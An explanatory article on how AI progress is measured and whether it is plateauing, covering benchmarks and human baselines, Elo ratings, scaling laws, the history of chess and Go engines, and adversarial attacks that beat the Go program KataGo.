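# The pace of AI progress in motor control, speech recognition and board games, and whether it is reaching a plateau

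## How progress is measured and what a plateau would look like

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same task and comparing their results with each other and with human performance. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s and the best Go players in the 2010s. They later matched people at transcribing some kinds of speech and, in 2025 and 2026, beat them at several physical sports. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, now answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. People disagree about whether progress will continue at this pace, speed up or reach a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown in what the systems can do. Much of the disagreement is about measurement, because how fast the same results seem to be improving can depend on the scale used.

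### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a dataset and a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other and with people. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of over 14 million images, and Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes the goal as identifying as many of them as possible. A record on a well-known benchmark brings recognition, so researchers work towards it. For that reason, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks as steering progress as well as measuring it.

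The human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark, and it depends heavily on who took the test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gathers published baselines and sorts them into average people, skilled generalists, experts in the subject and top performers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the exam's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. A model that scores 60% is therefore far above one human baseline and far below the other. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the baselines come from one person each. A computer science PhD student scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Scores also differ between groups of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level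 science questions, one group of PhD-level specialists scored 81.2% and another, which OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%.

Progress in games is usually measured against the world champion, and programs can take decades to get from the level of an average player to that of a champion. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Image classification on ImageNet went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

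Comparisons between models and people also depend on test conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had surpassed people at understanding text, and found too many unfair comparisons to conclude either that they had or that they hadn't. Reviewers have since written checklists that address this problem. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this item only if its creators state the human score and explain how they got it, including whether the people were average or expert. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about which humans took part, under which conditions, and what still limits the comparison with a model.

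### Elo ratings and word error rates

Games have no answer key, so players are scored against each other. Chess uses the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has a gap of −400 and an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the opponent. The expected score is 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.64 with a 100-point lead. Only the difference between ratings is meaningful, and only among players who have played each other or shared opponents, so a rating of 2,500 on one website may not equal 2,500 on another.

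Chatbots now have ratings of this kind. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic's top model was rated 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI's was rated 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By the chess formula, a 22-point gap means the leader would win about 53% of the votes between them.

Speech recognition uses the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

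Suppose someone says "the last ferry leaves the north harbour at nine tonight" and the machine writes "the last fairy leaves north harbour at about nine tonight". It has substituted "fairy" for "ferry", dropped the second "the" and inserted "about". Three errors against the ten words spoken give an error rate of 30%. The formula counts all errors equally, although the missing "the" hardly matters and "fairy" changes the meaning of the sentence. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

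### Exponentials, S-curves and power laws

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

The starting value is x₀, the growth rate is r, and the quantity doubles every 0.69/r years. Nothing physical grows this way for ever. Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point where the yearly gains are largest, and then levels off. The standard form is the logistic curve:

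x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of the inflection. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 beside it that growth is almost exponential. At t₀ that term equals 1, so the value is always half the ceiling, L/2. The two curves below both double every year at the start, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 100 and its inflection in year 10.

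| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.389 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 6.25 | 5.88 |
| 8 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 12 | 400 | 80 |
| 14 | 1,600 | 94 |

In year 4 the curves differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in most measurements of AI. An observer in that year could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone that it was 65 times the current value. A good fit to an exponential in the past is therefore weak evidence for or against a later plateau. The rule that the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point helps only if the observer already knows that growth has reached that point and the growth is logistic, since other S-shaped curves have their inflection points at other fractions of the ceiling.

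Both formulas track a quantity over time. A scaling law instead relates performance to what developers put in: the size of the model, the amount of data, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. It is usually a power law:

error = a · C^(−b)

If error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. An error of 3.00 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12 with successive tenfold increases. The improvements shrink slowly (0.33, 0.29, 0.26), but each one takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute. For language models, the error is usually pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

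### Three things called a plateau

People use "plateau" for a benchmark that no longer separates the best systems, for shrinking gains per unit of input, and for shrinking gains per year. Any one of these can occur without the others.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too similar to distinguish statistically and are close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores are similar but well below that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new type of model may separate the scores again. Models can surpass the human baseline without saturating a benchmark, because their scores may still differ clearly from one another.

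The team measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected statistical error in that gap to get R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores bunch together. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, R is about 0.45 and the index about 0.8. The team classes an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

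That count depends on how the index was built. To keep very large tests from dominating, the team used the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If all 10,000 were counted, the same two-point gap would be about 4.5 times its expected error and the index would fall almost to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every model is stuck at a low score can count as highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though not by a statistically significant margin. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

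Scores can level off because a benchmark is saturated, even while models are still improving. In April 2023 Stanford HAI reported minimal gains on most of the benchmarks it followed, which had little room left for improvement. The best accuracy on ImageNet, for example, was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. But in its 2026 report Stanford HAI recorded a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions chosen to be hard for AI.

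Under a power law, gains per unit of input shrink from the start, so shrinking gains do not indicate a change in the trend. Yearly progress depends on how fast the inputs grow. With the exponent of 0.05, a developer who raises compute tenfold every year cuts the error by 11% every year, indefinitely. If compute only doubles each year, the yearly cut drops to about 3% under the same law. Better training methods can increase the yearly cut by getting more from the same compute. A plateau in capability is a lasting slowdown in yearly progress, and neither a saturated benchmark nor a power law is enough to establish one.

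### How the scale changes the picture

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%. If a system starts with a 20% error rate and halves it every year, its scores run 80, 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75. The yearly gain drops from 10 points to 1.25 even though the errors keep halving. The highest achievable score is often below 100% because some questions have faulty answers. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems for models to fix, where OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

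Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale can affect the way progress looks. For example, a program could start 800 points below a champion and gain 400 points every decade while the champion's rating stays the same.

| Decade | Rating relative to the champion | Expected score | Program's expected score divided by champion's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 0.1 |
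| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | +400 | 91% | 10 |
| 4 | +800 | 99% | 100 |

All three columns describe the same games. The rating rises in a straight line, which makes progress look steady. The expected score follows an S-curve (the Elo formula is a logistic curve), so progress appears to level off after the third decade. The ratio in the last column grows exponentially, which makes progress look explosive.

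To say that progress is speeding up, one needs an interval scale, on which each added unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability in general has no such scale. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, illustrates the difficulty with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems, but the score doesn't show whether the model has become much better at mathematics or has gained one missing skill that had blocked it on 60 similar problems. Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures that have units of their own, such as Elo ratings or the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The choice of measure still affects the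 shape of the trend. Recent progress curves upwards when measured in hours but looks much closer to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks.

Changing a test's scale while keeping the scores in the same order does not affect which of two systems scored higher, or the date on which a machine first beat a particular person or group. Claims about overtaking are therefore more reliable than claims about acceleration, which can depend on the scale used.

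### A chart that invites misreading

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* puts twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023 on one set of axes. Human performance is 0 and each benchmark's starting score is −100. The data come from Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, which gives the calculation:

plotted value = 100 × (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

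The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and this affects how steep the lines are. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first published systems scored 80% on one and 30% on the other. A gain of five percentage points lifts the first line from −100 to −50 and the second only to −92. A line may therefore be steep because the first systems were already close to human scores.

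The formula also limits how far a line can rise. If people score 90% and the first system scored 40%, a perfect score is plotted at +20. This ceiling makes lines that climb quickly flatten just above zero, which looks like machines settling at human level. The zero line is also inconsistent, because it represents different people on different benchmarks.

The chart's "speech recognition" line tracks one benchmark, Switchboard, which consists of recorded conversations, and its "reading comprehension" line tracks a question-answering set called SQuAD 1.1. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, written in 2024 about a similar chart in *Nature*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. The training data may have included the test questions or similar ones. Systems also find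 shortcuts. One skin-cancer classifier relied partly on whether a photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared less often in pictures of harmless growths. A high score also may not predict useful work the way it does for a person.

A newer chart from Stanford HAI, with results up to 2025, shows each score as a percentage of the human baseline. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best systems reached 66.3%, up from about 12%. The human baseline, set by computer science students who did not know the software, is 72.4%. The best systems therefore score 92% on the newer chart's scale and, taking 12% as the starting score, −10 on the older one.

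## Chess engines, from beginner to far beyond the champion

Chess programs, or engines, took 40 to 50 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the world champion, and they have kept improving since. Elo ratings cover most of that time, so chess provides an unusually long record of progress before and after engines overtook the world champion.

### From beginner to champion

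AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human performance range, from 1957 to 2006. The start date is less certain than the end date. Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM mainframe in 1957, was apparently the first to play complete games. AI Impacts gives it a beginner's rating of about 800, based on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cited no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950.

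Match results are a better guide to the middle of the record. *Chess and Informatics*, a talk by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, lists the main ones. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. A program first reached a master's rating in 1981, and programs beat grandmasters in 1988. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. By these dates, programs took 24 years to go from beginner to master and another 16 to beat the champion.

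AI Impacts uses two different dates for when computers overtook the best human chess players. *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to the Deep Blue match. The 49-year estimate runs to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, compared with 2,851 for Kasparov, the top-rated human.

Both dates are uncertain. Deep Blue won under tournament conditions, but a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of who was stronger. If two players are equal and draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The Swedish list draws on thousands of games, but they were all between engines. *Giraffe*, a 2015 paper about a chess engine that taught itself, notes that computers and people have played too few officially rated games to link the two scales accurately, though it still gives its own ratings on the human scale.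 Rybka's lead of 51 points could easily come from an error in that link. Engines took about 40 years to go from beginner to champion level by the Deep Blue date, and 49 by the Rybka date.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores positions with an evaluation function. The search starts with the engine's own legal moves, adds the opponent's replies to each, then the engine's answers to those, and so on, forming a tree of positions. Each move by one player adds a level, called a ply. The engine scores the positions at the ends of the branches, usually in units of one pawn. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each player always picks the best move for their own side.

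Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, which lead to positions worth +0.3 and +0.5 pawns to the engine. The opponent would pick the first, so A is worth +0.3. If the first reply to move B leads to −1.0, B can't be worth more than −1.0. That is already worse than A, so the engine can skip the other replies to B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, chooses the same move as a full search but examines far fewer positions.

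The game tree grows exponentially with search depth. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn. Looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means 1,000,000.

For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand. They assigned points to each piece and adjusted the total for features such as an exposed king. Deep Blue used fairly simple algorithms of this kind, and its strength came mostly from speed. With 480 chips built for chess, it could examine 200 million positions a second.

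Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, adopted a small neural network for evaluation in September 2020. The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. Its first layer is large, but each move changes only a few inputs, so the engine updates the layer's previous result instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to use deep in the search. The new version was roughly 130 points stronger than the one before, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1.

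The network learns from positions that already have scores. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero. That engine has a larger network and is modelled on DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero.

### Hardware, software and the straight line

The top rating on the Swedish computer chess association's list was 1,631 in 1984, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020. It rose about 58 points a year until 2006, when engines overtook the human champion, and about 47 a year after that. AI Impacts found that the trend from 1984 to 2018 was close to a straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The association had introduced faster computers and a much stronger version of the Rybka engine at the same time.

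Computing power, by contrast, grew exponentially. The engines that Thompson and colleagues studied, from 1957 to 2019, gained an average of 37.6 points a year while the computing power they used rose by 38% a year. The way the tree grows explains how both can be true. If there are ten possible moves per turn, ten times the computing power pays for just one more ply. In general:

depth in plies = log(positions searched) / log(moves per turn)

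Exponential growth in computing power therefore adds depth at a steady rate. If each extra ply is worth a similar number of points, the rating rises in a straight line. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 extra points. At 38% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, which works out to 34 points a year, close to the actual gain of 37.6.

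They attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. This probably overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit between ratings and computing power also includes some of the gains from software.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, separated the effects of software and hardware by running Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, with the computing power of older machines. The engine reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, with the computing power of a 486 desktop from 1994. Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using search speeds from real PCs, and found that the engine needed a PC from 1997. PCs running the engines of their own time reached that level only in about 2006. Better software was therefore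 equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress, although Hippke warns that matching search speeds to years can be wrong by a factor of a few.

In the 2021 experiment, Stockfish 8 needed to search only about 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue could search that many in half a millisecond.

The same experiment shows how much one engine gains from extra computing power. In each row below, the engine has a sixteenth of the computing power it had in the row above.

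| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Hippke measured the differences one halving at a time, at first with only 100 games per match. That is too few to measure the 14 points lost in the first halving precisely, but the loss grows over later halvings by much more than the error. Another engine, Houdini 3, also gained less from each doubling as its speed rose, though its gains persisted to higher speeds than Stockfish 8's.

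A single engine thus has sharply diminishing returns from extra speed, but the historical record is nearly straight because it follows a succession of engines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers design an engine for the computers of its day. When that engine's gains from extra speed begin to shrink, a newer engine can make better use of the same hardware.

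Hippke also tested old engines on new computers in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too wide to measure. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was closer in strength to Stockfish 13, from 2021, but needed 32 times as much computing power to equal it. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those years. The software gain was therefore equivalent to five doublings of computing power, compared with about three from hardware. Hippke's own estimate, based on rating points, attributes 50 to 70% of the gain to software. All these games were fast, and the split could differ in longer games.

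### Beyond the champion

The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. In February 2026 Stockfish 18, running on one processor, had a rating of 3,612 on the engine list that Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported. A player rated 2,850 who meets an engine rated 3,600 faces a gap of 750 points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(750/400)) ≈ 0.013

That is 1.3 points from 100 games, or two or three draws and no wins. The two ratings come from separate pools, so the true gap is uncertain. The champion's expected score is 4% if the engine's rating is 200 points too high on the human scale and 0.4% if it is 200 points too low, so the champion would lose nearly every game in either case.

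Even engine lists disagree. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes two lists for forms of chess that shuffle the starting pieces, and Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4,093 on one and 3,829 on the other. Pohl (2026), an independent tester, calls his ratings "Celo", short for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human scale exists at this level.

Gains in playing strength are easier to compare than absolute levels. For each of Stockfish's last four major versions, the table shows the improvement the developers reported and the version's rating in Pohl's long games on fixed hardware.

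| Version | Date | Developers' reported gain over the previous major version | Pohl's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 3,811 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | 3,846 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 3,875 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | 3,905 |

The developers' figures come from matches between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate progress. Hippke found a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13 in such matches, but only 379 on a list that included many other engines. Pohl's figures are lower than the developers', at about 30 points a year. That is less than the 47 a year on the Swedish list from 2006 to 2020, but only the Swedish figure includes gains from faster computers, so the difference doesn't establish a slowdown.

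The Swedish list flattened for a time. In December 2022 its leader was only 17 points above the leader of July 2020, and Stockfish 15 was level with Stockfish 13, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022). Stockfish's progress later sped up in Pohl's own tests, although in December 2025 he had expected it to stall again after the next gains, as he wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025). Version 18 gained 29 points over version 17 in 16 months, and version 19 gained 30 points over version 18 in seven months. A development version from 22 November 2026 scored another 15 points higher, with a margin of error of 9.

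### Draws and perfect play

Strong players draw more often, which makes further improvement hard to see in the ratings. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) reports that elite human players draw up to 65–75% of their games and the top engines draw 95%. In correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks per move and most events let them consult engines, top players also draw about 95% of their games. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) examined 149,731 correspondence games between players 50 points apart. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the top, where draws were almost inevitable.

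Draws have also become more common in ordinary human chess. The share of draws exceeded its pre-pandemic monthly peak in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, just after Stockfish's first neural version appeared. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* suggests that players prepared better with the new engine, but it had no data on who used the engine and can't rule out other changes during the pandemic as the cause.

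A high share of draws limits how far one player can pull ahead in the ratings. Let d be the share of games that end in draws, and suppose the stronger player wins all the others:

largest possible lead = 400 · log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

One player's rating lead over another can reach 191 points when half their games are drawn, but only 17 when 95% are drawn, however much better that player understands the game. Flat ratings among top engines can therefore be a sign that the test is saturated.

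Testers have responded by making the test harder. Pohl starts games from opening positions that favour White, so that a stronger engine can win with White and draw with Black. Of 39,000 games in his tests, White won 36.5%, Black won 0.1% and the rest were draws. Draws in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship peaked at 81 in 2019 and fell to 36 in 2026, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. More one-sided openings are probably the reason, since stronger engines should draw more often from balanced positions.

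Chess has a ceiling on playing strength. The game is finite and both players can see the whole position, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Databases contain perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces, and Hippke estimates that using them adds only about 50 points to an engine's rating. Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw, although nobody has proved it. If it is a draw, a perfect player would never lose, but it couldn't beat an opponent who made no losing mistake.

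Nobody knows what rating perfect play would earn. In Banks's 2024 forum thread, *Progress over the last 18 years*, one contributor guessed from draw rates that a player becomes unbeatable at around 4,200, when Stockfish was rated about 3,640. The guess applies at best to one rating list, because the figure depends on the pool of opponents and the openings. Draws among top engines suggest that they are already close to perfect play when they start from the normal position. Perfect play is far above the level of the best human players, and engine ratings kept rising at nearly the same rate for more than a decade after engines passed those players.

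## Go and games with hidden pieces

Chess engines improved at a nearly steady rate for decades, but Go programs stayed at amateur level for about 30 years and then passed the best human players within two years.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A weaker player can receive a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before play starts. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone.

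### Thirty years of amateur play, then a jump

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and says programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. The early dates are rough because programs rarely entered human tournaments. In 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, received an 11-stone handicap against each of three trainee professionals from Taiwan and beat two of them. That result puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, or 14 stones below the top professional rank, on the scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

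From about 2000 to 2006, faster computers hardly improved Go programs. Chess engines could use extra speed to search deeper, but a Go player has several hundred possible moves early in the game, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work several hundredfold. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a position by playing many semi-random games from it and spent most of them on the moves that had done best so far. Extra processors then became useful again. *Learning to Play* (2026) rates older programs with hand-written rules, such as GNU Go, at medium amateur level and tree-search programs, such as MoGo and Crazy Stone, at strong amateur level.

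Go programmers began trying deep neural networks in late 2014. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game (Fortune, 2016). In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

Five months later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Chess engines took six to eight years to gain that much, but matches between related programs tend to exaggerate progress, as with Stockfish.

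Some of the jump came from spending on hardware. At one event in November 2014 the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan, according to computer-go.info. AlphaGo also used a better method, and hardware alone is unlikely to explain the jump, since Go programs had gained almost nothing from faster processors before 2006.

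### Two networks and a search tree

AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, higher for more promising moves, which reduces the number of moves the search has to consider. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, which reduces the need to play games out to the end.

The search builds its tree one position at a time:

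1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each step.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and runs the networks on it.
3. It passes the estimated value back along the path and updates the average for each move on the way.
4. After many repetitions, the program plays the move that the search has tried most often.

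The score in the first step usually has this form:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far and P is its probability from the policy network. N counts how often the search has tried any move from this position, n counts how often it has tried this one, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 60 tries scores 0.63. A second move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 19 tries scores 0.65, so the search tries it next despite its lower average. Researchers call each repetition of the search a visit and measure how much a program searches in visits per move.

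In self-play, a program learns from games against itself. The search usually finds better moves than the policy network would choose alone, so after each game, training adjusts the policy network towards the search's choices. It also adjusts the value network towards the game's actual result. The improved networks then guide a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from.

The original AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games before self-play began. The program also used hand-designed inputs and combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero removed the human games, most of the hand-designed inputs and the quick games, and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. AlphaZero removed the parts specific to Go, so the same method could learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Starting from random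 moves, it reached superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips for the training.

KataGo, a free program released in 2019, uses the same approach with additions that speed up learning, such as predicting which player will own each point. It soon became the strongest Go program available to the public.

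### Training compute and strength in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how the strength of AlphaZero-style programs at the game Hex depends on training compute. Hex players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game suits such a study because a researcher can make it harder by enlarging the board, and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the maximum possible strength on those boards is known.

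Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 players, and rated them using about 700 million games between them. The training took only about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

The best rating for a given amount of compute followed the same S-shaped path on every board. It stayed flat at the level of random play, climbed, and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb:

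rating = constant + 500 · log₁₀(training compute)

Doubling the compute adds about 150 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 70% by the Elo formula. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three. On the 9×9 board, perfect play is about 2,000 points above random play, so going from one to the other takes roughly four tenfold increases in compute. Each increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

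Jones also varied the amount of search during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. A network with ten times the training compute could play as well with about 15 times less search, for example by searching 10 positions per move instead of 150. Training happens once but search happens at every move, so for a program that plays many games, extra training takes less total compute than extra search.

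Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar relationship in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and derived the best network size for a given amount of compute. They also showed that the straight line in Elo points is equivalent to a power law, because the ratio of two players' expected scores grows exponentially with the gap in their ratings. With Jones's slope, ten times the compute multiplies that ratio by about 18. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) lists these results among the earliest power laws found in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). All three games are much smaller than Go, so the slopes may not apply to it.

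### Superhuman programs that lose to bad play

A program trained by self-play only meets opponents that play as it does, so it may never lose a game because of a weakness they all share. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker began with random moves and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones as it began to win. When searching for a move, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

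The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After the team added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The team trained a second attacker against KataGo with the new rule in place. This one builds a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than any person in normal play. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

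The attacker used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings rank all players on a single scale, so no set of ratings can describe this cycle.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that the weakness was first discovered around 2020 or 2021 and that other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared it.

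From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. After further training, however, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat every version often:

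| Version attacked | Its visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates can't be compared across repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs had different amounts of search. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

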